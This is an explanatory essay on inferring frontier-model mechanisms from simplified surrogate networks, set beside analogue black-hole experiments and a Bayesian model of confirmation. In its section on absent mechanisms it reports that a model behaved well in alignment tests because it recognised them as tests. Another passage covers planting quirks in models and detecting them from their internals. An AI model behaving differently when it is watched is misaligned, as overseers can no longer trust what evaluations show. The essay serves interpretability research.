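# When findings from simplified neural networks count as evidence about frontier models

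## What is a surrogate network, and what can be inferred from one?

A surrogate network is a simpler neural network that researchers study in place of the one they want to understand, the target model. Researchers use surrogates in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by working out the function of its internal parts. The target is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Nobody can yet work out what every part of a frontier model does, so much of what researchers know about the inner workings of neural networks comes from small or artificial ones. Applying that knowledge to frontier models requires a further argument.

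### Inside a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers that training gradually adjusts to reduce the network's errors, and they stay fixed after training. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. Weights are like the formulas in a spreadsheet, and activations are like the values those formulas produce when someone enters new data.

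Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can move information from a name to a later "she". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, passing its vector through a large set of units called neurons. A last step turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

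A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the fact that a passage is in French. Looking for features in single neurons mostly fails, because individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the extensive evidence for this. Researchers now more often look for a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Directions can overlap, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions (called superposition) as long as few of them are active together.

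A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the network. In ablation, they replace the activity of some part with zero or an average value and see how the output changes. In patching, they replace it with activity recorded on a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model is given "the capital of France is" while the experimenter inserts activity recorded on the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the patched part carries information about which country the sentence names. The experiment cannot detect information that the two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

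### Why researchers use stand-ins

Ordinary dense models are hard to interpret because nearly all their weights are nonzero, so almost everything in them affects almost everything else. In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2 small, a modest language model even then, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". This is a very simple behaviour, but according to the essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, the circuit took more than two dozen attention heads, and the analysis did not attempt to explain the MLP layers. Ablating part of a dense model also gives unclear results, because other parts often compensate for the one removed.

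The computation required makes this worse. Each intervention normally requires running the model again, and a large model has an enormous number of parts to intervene on. The most popular methods for finding features involve training an extra network for each layer under study, typically with more parameters than the layer has.

Companies also generally keep the weights of their most capable models private, so outside researchers can read the outputs but cannot record activations or ablate parts of the model. Even insiders cannot afford to train a frontier model ten times from different random starting points to see whether the same mechanism appears each time. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described near-complete reverse engineering as still "far out of reach", and the company's interpretability team had by then dropped it as a main goal.

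### Four kinds of surrogate

A toy network learns an artificial task small enough for researchers to analyse completely. The standard example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five is two. A person would add and then subtract twelve, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms. It represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by combining rotations. Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, uses "toy" more broadly, for any setup in which either the network or the data is simple, so a full-sized language model trained on a made-up task would count. In the narrower sense, both are simple, which makes a complete analysis possible.

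Developers often release one language model design in several sizes, all trained on the same text, and the small versions can serve as surrogates. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used four sizes from the Pythia family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each. Such models are trained on the same task as the target, predicting real text, and experiments on them take little compute. But they are also dense, so their computations are still tangled together, though on a smaller scale.

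Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers from scratch while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They then pruned each model down to the part responsible for a hand-made task. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* contrasts this with earlier work that started with dense networks and tried to untangle them. The pruned circuits are small and readable, but dense models may not contain the same ones, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

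To build a replacement model, researchers record the target's activations on a large body of text and fit a simpler network to reproduce them. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, takes in the activations at one point in the model and learns to rebuild them from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. A transcoder does the same but predicts the activations of the next layer. Replacement models are the only one of the four kinds of surrogate built from the target's activations, whereas toy networks and weight-sparse transformers, for example, don't depend on the target at all.

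A replacement model has the advantage of being fitted to the network under study, but the fit is imperfect, and experimenters can measure by how much. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The directions an autoencoder learns also depend on the text used to fit it. Autoencoders fitted to general text tend to lack a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while ones fitted to chat transcripts have it. And because a replacement model is fitted to match the target's activations, it can reproduce them through different mechanisms from the target's. Fitting the model to its target therefore doesn't settle whether the two work alike. Researchers still have to ask about faithfulness, the degree to which an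 explanation describes what the network actually computes.

A surrogate network can belong to more than one kind. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* mentions "bridges", trained connections that link a sparse model's internal representations to those of an existing dense model on a narrow range of inputs. A sparse model with bridges is partly a replacement model.

### The inference, written out

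Suppose researchers have found a mechanism *m* in a surrogate and want to say that a frontier model has it too. The argument runs:

1. The surrogate has mechanism *m*.
2. The surrogate resembles the target in certain respects.
3. Those respects settle whether *m* occurs.
4. Therefore the target has *m*.

Researchers can be wrong about whether the surrogate has *m*, even though they have studied it directly. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability papers regularly present hypotheses as conclusions, and they list interpretations that looked convincing but later turned out to be false. The risk is lowest for toy networks, where a complete analysis leaves little room for error. Simplifying a surrogate makes it easier to be sure what it contains, but also makes it less like a frontier model.

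Most of the resemblances between a surrogate network and a frontier model can be looked up, because architecture, training objective, size and data are documented for open models and partly known for closed ones.

The hardest claim to establish is that the features a surrogate shares with its target determine whether *m* occurs. Examining the surrogate's internals cannot establish this, because the claim is about what causes mechanisms to form in networks generally. Trott describes a trained model as the product of its architecture, starting parameters and dataset, and points out that the field has no clear principles for saying which of these matter for which mechanisms. Trott compares this to a sampling problem, but while pollsters know roughly what a representative sample of voters looks like, nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be.

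Such an inference can fail between model families. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) recounts earlier studies' findings that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit for the John-and-Mary task, while Pythia models of every size share a different one. So knowing that a model is a transformer that learned from ordinary text and can do this task is not enough to infer which circuit it uses. Knowing its family may be enough, at least for this task and these sizes.

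Researchers usually support the claim by varying the conditions. If *m* turns up across random seeds, sizes and datasets, then those factors probably do not decide whether it forms. Liu describes a common complaint against toy models, that what works in one "may not work in a real model", or may work there for other reasons. In response, Liu recommends moving from the toy model to the real one by changing one feature of the network or the data at a time. If the behaviour differs between the two models, it must change at some step, and the researcher can find out which. This is good advice for as many steps as researchers can carry out. Frontier models differ from open ones in several ways at once, including scale and long training by reinforcement learning, and outsiders usually cannot carry out the final steps.

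### Different conclusions need different amounts of resemblance

Researchers sometimes want to draw conclusions other than that the target has *m*. Some of these require much less resemblance between the surrogate and the target, and some require more. The order below is rough because resemblance is not a single quantity.

| Conclusion | What the surrogate must share with the target |
|---|---|
| A network can compute something this way | Nothing, unless the claim names a particular kind of network |
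| A general claim about networks is false | Nothing, provided the surrogate falls under the general claim |
| An analysis method fails where the right answer is known | The properties that the method relies on |
| The target contains *m* | Every factor that decides whether *m* forms |
| *m* explains most of a behaviour | The same, plus a similar lack of rival mechanisms |
| The target lacks *m* | Every factor that could produce *m*, including scale and later training |
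| A numerical law holds | The same, plus a known rule for how the numbers change with size |

#### Possibility

The modular-addition network shows that ordinary training can lead a transformer to do arithmetic with rotations. This is true however frontier models do arithmetic. Philosophers of science call this sort of result a how-possibly explanation, and they have worked out what it can be used for by studying toy models in other sciences.

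*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) discusses Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling placed two groups of agents at random on a grid and let each agent move to an empty spot whenever fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belonged to its own group. Segregated blocks soon form. The model shows that segregation can arise among people without strongly racist attitudes, which many would have doubted, but it does not show why Chicago is segregated. That would require a how-actually explanation, which has to cite factors that are really at work in the target and use assumptions that are at least approximately true.

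Reutlinger and colleagues argue that a toy model can reach this higher standard when it is based on a well-confirmed theory. Their example is a model of the solar system containing only the Sun and one planet. The model is false, but Newtonian mechanics specifies how to add the other planets, and so how much the simplification matters. They call such models embedded. They call Schelling's grid autonomous because it is not based on a comparable theory. They think some autonomous models are best read as showing what could happen, but they do not claim that such models can never explain what actually happens.

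On this test, toy networks look autonomous. An astronomer can add Jupiter to the two-body calculation, but nobody can calculate what a hundred billion extra weights would do to the modular-addition circuit. Sharkey and colleagues review the main theories of why neural networks generalise and find that none yet provides objects that interpretability researchers can readily use.

There is one respect in which a toy network is better off than Schelling's grid. The grid is not a city, and a critic can ask whether real people could ever behave like the agents on it. A toy transformer is a transformer, and its mechanism exists in a network that somebody actually trained. (Reutlinger and colleagues deliberately confine themselves to mathematical models, so their account covers trained networks only by extension.)

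A surrogate may also support a claim slightly stronger than bare possibility. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* draws on the philosopher James Nguyen's idea that we can reason from what is inevitable in a toy model to what its target is susceptible to, and from a specific fact to a vaguer one. Segregation is inevitable in Schelling's model, so a city whose residents have mild preferences about their neighbours is susceptible to segregation. Sullivan writes about machine-learning models used to study the world, such as skin cancer classifiers, but the inference also suits surrogates well. If a surrogate adds by rotation, for instance, we might infer that transformers trained on periodic tasks are prone to solutions of this kind. Sullivan adds that when the link between model and target is in doubt, the model gives only a how-possibly explanation. A claim of susceptibility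 still needs some reason to think that the same pressures act on both networks.

#### Counterexamples

One network can refute a universal claim, even if it is very unlike a frontier model. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent all concepts as directions in their activations, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that this is false for some models, which is enough to refute it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply the same reasoning to debates about human language. If a theorist claims that nobody could learn some grammatical pattern without an innate constraint, a model that learns it without the constraint counts against that claim, even if nothing inside the model resembles a brain. To show how people actually learn the pattern, they argue, the model would also have to predict human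 behaviour broadly and match the human mechanism in its internal structure.

When one small network disproves a claim about all networks, the claim's defenders can always narrow it to "most networks" or "networks above a certain size". The counterexample is little evidence against either narrower claim.

#### Tests of methods

Researchers also use surrogates to test interpretability methods. They can compile a simple program into a transformer's weights, so that they know every step of the computation in advance, and then check whether a method recovers it. Failure is more informative than success, because a method that struggles with a small, clean network probably doesn't work on frontier models either. A method that passes may have passed because the test was easy.

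Failing an easy test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a method starts with a 30% chance of working on frontier models, every method that works on them would pass the easy test, and 90% of all methods pass it. Passing raises the chance from 30% to 33% (0.30 divided by 0.90), while failing lowers it to zero.

Real tests are harder to interpret, because a toy network can be difficult for a method in ways that a frontier model is not. Sparse autoencoders are designed for networks with many features, each rarely active. If a sparse autoencoder fails on a toy network with four features that are always active, that is little evidence that it would fail on a frontier model, because the toy network doesn't meet the method's assumptions.

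The warning about success has experimental support. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks in models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk by seven training methods, adjusting the training so that the versions displayed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internals with four techniques, and the results varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data rather than adding them afterwards, and generally much harder when a model picked them up by imitating another model's outputs. Earlier successes on planted quirks had come mostly from models with the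 quirk added afterwards, so those scores partly reflected how easy the test was.

#### Claims about the target

The claim that the target contains *m* relies on the full argument, and the most convincing cases tend to include some evidence from the target itself. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took a refusal direction, a direction in the activations that governs whether a model declines a request, and carried it from one model to another using a linear map between their residual streams. They fitted the map on unlabelled prompts and tested the result by adding or removing the direction in the second model. Across 110 pairs of models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, they found that how much carried over depended on which prompts they had used to fit the map. They learned what to look for from the first model, but they located it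 using the second model's activations and confirmed it by intervening on that model.

It is harder to infer from a surrogate that *m* explains most of a behaviour in a large model than that *m* is present there. A network trained on one task is unlikely to contain much besides *m*, so *m* accounts for nearly all of what it does. A large model may have *m* and several other mechanisms that produce the same output. For example, induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, appear in models of many sizes. Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how far they are responsible for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

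Among claims about single mechanisms, the claim that a mechanism is absent is the least likely to hold for other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become good at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind's account, the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations. Earlier models did not show this test awareness. Anyone who had searched one of them for it, found nothing, and concluded that later models would lack it too would have been wrong.

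Numerical laws require the most evidence to infer from a surrogate network. Trott measured how much attention the heads in Pythia models pay to the immediately preceding token. Heads that specialise in this appear after about a thousand training steps, or 2 billion tokens, at all four model sizes, and a single curve fitted to all the models accounts for 95% of the variation. Yet in the larger models the specialisation starts earlier, rises more steeply and reaches a higher peak. The finding that these heads form early in training therefore carries over from 14 million parameters to 410 million, but the exact onset and peak height don't carry over unless someone first works out how they change with size.

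### The "model organism" argument

Biologists learned a great deal of genetics from fruit flies and *E. coli*. Sharkey and colleagues ask what the fruit fly of interpretability should be, and their case for choosing one is largely practical. When many groups study the same few networks, they can check each other's results, reuse each other's tools and catch mistaken interpretations sooner. An ideal model organism would be open and cheap to run, with public training data, a training process that others can repeat, and copies grown from several random seeds. It would also be representative of a broad range of systems. They judge that the favourites so far, the modular-addition transformer and GPT-2, meet only some of these conditions. (Szablewski and colleagues use "model organism" in another sense that is now common in AI safety, for a model deliberately trained to misbehave or to have some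 odd trait.)

The same review also warns that a field that studies only its model organisms may pile up true statements about them that help nobody, and may come to reward methods that work on toy models but fail in the settings that matter for safety. Google DeepMind's team goes further, urging researchers to work on current models and measure progress by whether they can do something useful with those models. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* replies that fully understanding a small model would teach researchers how to build tools for the next larger one, even if the original method never scales. The two sides disagree mainly about where an extra year of work is best spent, and less than it seems about what can be inferred from a surrogate.

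The appeal to model organisms is a fairly strong argument about how to organise research, but it gives much weaker support for inferences from surrogate to target. When biologists generalise from mice to humans, they can rely on common descent, because the two species often inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. Two separately trained networks have no such ancestry, so any mechanism they share has to come from similar architectures, data and objectives. Most of the conditions for a good model organism can be checked from a model's documentation, but representativeness cannot.

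## Can an experiment on one system confirm a claim about another?

Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor, but they consist of the same kinds of parts. Physicists who study black holes have a harder version of the problem. Nobody can experiment on a black hole, so since 2008 they have used water tanks, pulses of light and clouds of very cold atoms instead. These are called analogue experiments, in which researchers test one physical system to support a claim about another that they can't experiment on. Philosophers disagree about whether the results are evidence about black holes or only about the systems tested, and most of their arguments also apply to surrogate networks.

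### Black holes and dumb holes

In the mid-1970s Stephen Hawking combined quantum theory with general relativity and calculated that a black hole should give off faint heat, now called Hawking radiation. Most theoretical physicists believe the prediction, but nobody has observed the radiation. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thébault, 2016) puts the temperature of the radiation from a black hole as heavy as the Sun at about a hundred-millionth of that of the microwave background, the radiation that fills the sky.

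The calculation also has a known weakness, called the trans-Planckian problem. Gravity stretches radiation as it travels away from the event horizon, the surface from which no light can escape. Radiation that reaches a distant observer with an ordinary wavelength must therefore have started with one shorter than the Planck length, where physicists expect Hawking's assumptions to fail. Without a quantum theory of gravity, nobody knows whether the physics at that scale would prevent the radiation.

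In 1981 William Unruh applied Hawking's calculation to sound in a moving fluid. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, give the example of a bath with a loudspeaker below the drain. If the water runs out faster than sound travels through it, no sound from the speaker can get up into the bath. The place where the flow reaches the speed of sound is a horizon for sound, and Unruh called such a system a dumb hole, meaning a mute one. Small sound waves near the horizon obey equations of the same form as those for light in Hawking's model, so the calculation predicts a faint thermal emission of phonons, the quanta of sound.

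The fluid calculation has its own trans-Planckian problem, because it relies on wavelengths shorter than the distance between molecules, where a fluid can't sensibly be treated as continuous. But physicists can build a dumb hole and see whether the sound appears anyway.

Jeff Steinhauer, at the Technion in Israel, reported in 2016 that he had observed quantum Hawking radiation in a dumb hole, the sonic analogue of a black hole. Earlier experiments with water waves had shown only the non-quantum side of the effect. Steinhauer used a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum object, and swept a sharp step in energy along it to create a horizon. On one picture of Hawking radiation, it comes in pairs, with one partner escaping and the other trapped behind the horizon. An experimenter can measure both sides of a dumb hole's horizon and compare the partners,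 which no outside observer could do at a real black hole. Thébault reports that Steinhauer repeated the experiment 4,600 times over six days and found that density fluctuations on the two sides were correlated strongly enough to indicate quantum entanglement.

Physicists disagreed about what Steinhauer's experiment meant. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2018), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, quote Steinhauer calling it experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction, and Daniel Harlow calling it "an amusing feat of engineering" from which we can learn nothing about black holes.

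### The argument for confirmation

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that experiments on several kinds of dumb hole could confirm that real black holes radiate. In plain terms, the argument runs:

1. One model describes the fluid well enough under certain conditions.
2. Another model describes the black hole well enough under certain conditions.
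3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
4. Nobody can observe the black hole under those conditions.
5. Under the matching conditions, the fluid gives off the radiation.
6. Therefore the black hole gives it off too.

Matching equations are not enough to justify the last step, because the equations might hold in one system and fail in the other. So the three philosophers add a universality argument, that the behaviour does not depend on the details in which the two systems differ. Their main example comes from Unruh and Ralf Schützhold, who in 2005 represented the unknown short-distance physics as a change in how a wave's frequency depends on its wavelength. For a wide family of such changes, and under certain conditions, the radiation stayed the same to a first approximation. If that is right, the fluid's atomic structure and the unknown fine structure of spacetime make little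 difference to the radiation. Finding the effect in several media would further support the universality argument.

Many philosophers would call this an argument by analogy and give it little weight. Paul Bartha holds that analogies can show only that a hypothesis is plausible enough to be worth investigating. We already know the similarities, so pointing them out cannot make the hypothesis more probable. Thébault gives the example of Schaumann, a pharmacologist who saw in 1934 that meperidine made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann guessed that meperidine would also be a narcotic in people, and it was. On Bartha's view, the curled tails were a good reason to investigate the drug, but they did not confirm its effect on people.

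Dardashti and colleagues reply that a dumb-hole experiment, unlike an analogy, produces new evidence. They also point out that ordinary experiments need an argument for external validity, meaning that an effect found in the system studied also holds in the system of interest. For example, to learn how well the Earth's core conducts heat, geophysicists heated iron with lasers while squeezing it between diamonds. They had to argue that iron in a laboratory press behaves like iron in the core. Thébault concludes that analogue experiments can provide the same type of evidence as conventional ones, though perhaps not as strong, if a good enough universality argument supports them.

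### The Bayesian model

The 2018 paper restates the argument in probabilities. It uses four statements:

- **X:** the universality argument holds, so the unknown short-distance physics makes no difference in either system.
- **M:** the model of the black hole is adequate.
- **A:** the model of the fluid is adequate.
- **E:** the experiment detects the radiation.

X makes both M and A more likely, and A makes E more likely. The model has no direct link between A and M, because the two systems are made of different materials and follow different basic laws. The experiment is therefore evidence about the black hole only through X. Detecting the radiation makes A more likely, which makes X more likely, which makes M more likely.

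Dardashti and colleagues prove three results. The first is that E raises the probability of M, by

P(M|E) − P(M) = P(X) × P(not-X) × [P(M|X) − P(M|not-X)] × [P(A|X) − P(A|not-X)] × [P(E|A) − P(E|not-A)] ÷ P(E).

Each pair of square brackets measures the strength of one link. If any link has zero strength, the experiment provides no evidence about the black hole. The same is true if physicists are already certain about X, since the experiment then cannot change their confidence in X.

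The second result is that successful experiments on several different media each raise the probability of M, but the total increase cannot exceed P(not-X) × [P(M|X) − P(M|not-X)]. At best, the experiments make X certain, and M then has probability P(M|X). With the values that Dardashti and colleagues tried, three or four successes came close to this limit whenever X was initially more likely than not.

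The third result is that a successful experiment is less informative when physicists were already confident about the medium. Dardashti and colleagues infer that liquid helium would be a better choice than optical materials, because its physics is less certain.

### The same calculation for networks

For a surrogate network, let X be the claim that training produces the same mechanism, *m*, in both kinds of network. Let M be the claim that the target has *m*, A the claim that the surrogate has it, and E a positive result from experiments on the surrogate, such as ablations. X has to specify the mechanism, because a claim that the two kinds of network merely agree would not make *m* more likely in either of them.

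Suppose X is as likely to be true as false. If X is true, the target has *m* with probability 0.8 and the surrogate has it with probability 0.9. If X is false, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The experiments give a positive result 90% of the time when the surrogate has *m* and 10% of the time when it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Before any experiment, M has probability 0.50. A positive result has probability 0.82 if X is true (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.34 if X is false (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). One positive result raises the probability of X from 0.50 to 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.34), or 0.707. The probability of M rises to 0.707 × 0.8 + 0.293 × 0.2, or 0.62. The table extends the calculation to more surrogates and repeats it for a sceptic who initially gives X a 10% chance.

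| Independent surrogates with *m* found | P(M) if X starts at 0.5 | P(M) if X starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| One | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Any number | below 0.80 | below 0.80 |

The ceiling is 0.80 because, even if X is true, this target has a 20% chance of lacking *m*. It might be an exception for reasons that don't apply to any surrogate.

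With these numbers, one failure lowers M from 0.50 to 0.33, and one success plus one failure leaves it at 0.44. A failure changes M more than a success does, so a reader who hears only about the successes will end up too confident.

The table also assumes that the surrogates are independent, meaning that once we know whether X is true, one surrogate's result doesn't help us predict another's. Surrogates with the same architecture and training data break this assumption, because something they share might produce *m* in all of them even if X is false. If a second surrogate always gave the same result as the first, M would stay at 0.62. If it copied the first result half the time and was independent the other half, M would rise to 0.66 instead of 0.71. For example, the two GPT-2 models share a John-and-Mary circuit that the Pythia models lack. Anyone who had counted the GPT-2 models as independent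 confirmations of the circuit would have been too confident of finding it in the Pythia models.

The third result also applies to networks, with a qualification. If a toy network is so simple that everyone expects to find *m* in it whatever larger networks do, with a probability of 0.95 if X is true and 0.90 if X is false, then finding *m* there raises the probability of M only from 0.50 to 0.51. But the proof of the result combines the effects of raising P(A|X), P(A|not-X) and P(X). Raising P(A|X) alone has the opposite effect. If it goes from 0.9 to 1, finding *m* raises the probability of M to 0.64 rather than 0.62. So prior confidence in a surrogate is not always a drawback. The most informative surrogate would probably have *m* if X were true and probably lack it otherwise.

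### Does the argument beg the question?

Crowther and colleagues object to the second premise, that the model describes the black hole well enough. Hawking's prediction follows from that model, so anyone who assumes that real black holes fit it has already assumed that they radiate. They distinguish the claim that anything fitting the model radiates, which experiments on fluids can support, from the claim that real black holes radiate. The latter claim depends on whether black holes fit the model, which those experiments cannot show.

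They make the same objection to the Bayesian version. They argue that Dardashti and colleagues, by linking X to M, have already assumed that black holes probably belong in the same class as the fluids. Physicists could then become ever more certain that black holes radiate without observing one. They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks that any system with the right organisation is probably conscious, perhaps even the population of China as a whole, while a dualist gives this a 1% chance. Observing thousands of conscious humans would raise both of their probabilities, but the dualist can fairly object that observing humans is irrelevant to the question.

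The Bayesian argument, however, assumes much less than the numbered one. It requires only that M be more likely if X is true than if X is false. Crowther and colleagues grant that on this assumption the probability of M should rise. Thébault had thought it plausible that the support could become conclusive, but they deny this. In the example above, the support could not become conclusive, because the probability of M never exceeds 0.80, however many surrogates are used.

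Philosophers still dispute whether P(M|X) is higher than P(M|not-X), and by how much, and the theorem cannot settle this. Someone who sees no connection between fluids and black holes will make the two probabilities equal, and then no experiment on a fluid will change their mind about black holes. Dardashti and colleagues say that the theorem shows their reasoning is consistent but does not validate it. So the charge of circularity succeeds against the numbered argument, but against the Bayesian one it is better read as a demand for evidence that fluids and black holes are linked. Researchers who rely on surrogate networks face the same demand for evidence of a link between those networks and the models they stand in for.

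Others reply that the objection would rule out too much good science. Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, point to Galileo, who inferred that the Moon has mountains because its markings resembled the shadows of mountains on Earth. The inference assumed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, which was not well confirmed at the time. Astronomers also use the stars they have observed to predict properties of more distant ones. Evans and Thébault (2019), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, argue that we can have experimental knowledge of things we can neither reach nor manipulate, as long as an independent kind of reasoning supports the inference. They call this inductive triangulation. These replies undermine the general principle that an inaccessible target rules out confirmation, but they do not show that dumb holes are as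 good a guide to black holes as nearby stars are to distant ones.

### How good are the universality arguments?

The case for confirmation therefore depends heavily on X. Thébault, who helped develop that case, also co-wrote a critical study of the universality arguments behind it. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) compares these arguments with those that physicists developed from Kenneth Wilson's work. Wilson's methods explain why fluids and magnets follow the same numerical laws near certain phase transitions, by showing how microscopic differences become irrelevant at larger scales.

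Gryb and colleagues judge universality arguments on six qualities. Wilson's kind of argument does well on all six, but the arguments for Hawking radiation do not. Those that do well on robustness (the effect survives changes in the details of one kind of system) do poorly on universality (the effect appears in different kinds of system), and vice versa. The robust ones also do poorly on physical plausibility. Field (2021), in *Putting theory in its place*, agrees that the arguments for Hawking radiation look unconvincing beside Wilson's.

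Unruh and Schützhold's result also depends on its conditions. One is that the shortest waves near the horizon start in their lowest energy state, and nobody knows whether this is true of black holes. Another is a preferred frame of reference at the Planck scale, which would violate a basic symmetry of relativity. Crowther and colleagues note that experiments have made such a violation unlikely. In an earlier version of *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) also question the starting probability. Dardashti and colleagues think a rational physicist should give X a probability above one half, but a theorem that the radiation is robust under these conditions cannot justify that unless the conditions are probable.

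We have no calculation like Wilson's to show which differences between a surrogate and a frontier model become negligible, so support for X has to come from finding *m* in many different networks. Retraining one design from new random seeds takes fairly little compute and tests robustness, but X is a claim about universality, and testing that requires networks of different kinds. The 50% in the worked example is therefore a guess, and the sceptic's 10% is no less defensible.

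X also plays a different role in the two cases. Physicists want to know whether a black hole behaves like a fluid, and they hope that the small-scale details don't matter. Interpretability researchers can usually see that two networks behave alike, for instance that both can add, and want to know how each one does it. If several mechanisms can produce correct sums, correct sums are poor evidence for any one of them. An argument that behaviour doesn't depend on the underlying details would therefore weaken the inference to a shared mechanism. For networks, X has to be the claim that training produces the same mechanism despite differences in size, data or sparsity.

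### Material analogy

Nappo and Cangiotti think that both sides have made too much of universality. They go back to the philosopher Mary Hesse, who in 1963 distinguished formal from material analogies. Two systems are formally analogous if they share only a mathematical structure, as when someone applies ideas from quantum mechanics to financial transactions. A material analogy, such as the one between mice and humans in drug testing, can support a prediction. It has to meet three conditions:

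- **Materiality:** Scientists can recognise the similarities before they draw the inference, and without relying on it.
- **Relevance:** The similarities bear causally on the feature they want to predict.
- **No critical difference:** Nobody knows of a difference that undermines the analogy.

Dardashti and colleagues had said that dumb holes are not material analogues of black holes because the two share no physical property. Nappo and Cangiotti answer that Hesse did not require a shared physical property. They point out that both systems have a stable surface that traps waves, a maximum wave speed, and unknown or different physics at very short wavelengths. Physicists can accept these similarities without accepting Hawking's model, so the argument is not circular. The similarities are relevant because Hawking's derivation depends on how waves travel near a horizon and does not specify a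 mechanism for emitting them. Nappo and Cangiotti have found no critical differences so far. They conclude that the experiments provide limited support for Hawking's prediction.

The third condition is the easiest to pass just by not looking closely. Curiel (2021), in *Dumb Hole Disanalogies*, gives what he calls an off-the-cuff list of eleven differences between dumb holes and black holes. At a black hole, the quantum field and the spacetime it moves through are separate systems, while in a dumb hole a single fluid serves as both. High-frequency sound can also leak back through a sonic horizon, whereas nothing crosses back over an event horizon. Curiel doesn't think these differences ruin the analogy, but he wants physicists to check that the results hold despite them. He refers to John Norton's material theory of induction, which holds that detailed facts about a subject, not a general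 rule of inference, justify an inductive conclusion.

Surrogate networks easily meet the first condition, since anyone can check whether two networks share an architecture or a training objective. Researchers have to judge relevance separately for each mechanism. A shared objective of predicting text is obviously relevant to a grammar circuit, but perhaps less relevant to a behavior that a frontier model learned during later reinforcement learning. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the differences that make a surrogate easy to study could often change the mechanism. The limit on connections in a weight-sparse transformer restricts which circuits training can build, and a toy network with a separate dimension available for every feature can represent them all without superposition. Researchers who use such networks need evidence that the difference doesn't change the mechanism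 they are studying.

Nappo and Cangiotti also give different advice about which systems to study. They reject the idea that poorly understood media teach more, because physicists have to know a system well to recognise the effect in it. They would rather bring the experiment closer to the conditions of the target. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. It helps to have good tools for studying a surrogate, but not to have known already what they would find. In the worked example, raising the reliability of the experiments from 90% and 10% to 99% and 1% raises M after one success from 0.62 to 0.65.

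### What the experiments do show

Field (2021), in *The latest frontier in analogue gravity*, argues that analogue experiments are worth doing even if they confirm nothing about black holes. Many physicists now regard Hawking radiation as a general effect that waves show at any horizon, though Hawking happened to discover it in the case of gravity. On this view, a water tank that shows the effect is a real instance of it, so the experiment confirms the general effect directly. Whether black holes are another instance is still open, since quantum gravity might suppress the effect there.

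Experiments can also show how much an effect depends on ideal conditions. Field lists eight conditions that a fluid must satisfy before its equations match those of the simplest black hole, including zero viscosity and no rotation in the flow, and finds that real experiments rarely if ever satisfy them all. In 2017 a group in Nottingham observed superradiance, in which a rotating system amplifies the waves that strike it, in a whirlpool of draining water. The flow violated several of the conditions under which theory predicted the effect. This weakens the comparison with a rotating black hole, but it also shows that superradiance depends less on ideal conditions than the theory implied.

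Analogue experiments may even help theorists decide what to investigate. Field quotes the physicist Carlos Barceló, who observes that stable, long-lived horizons are hard to make in the laboratory. Barceló takes this as a reason to ask whether long-lived horizons form naturally in space.

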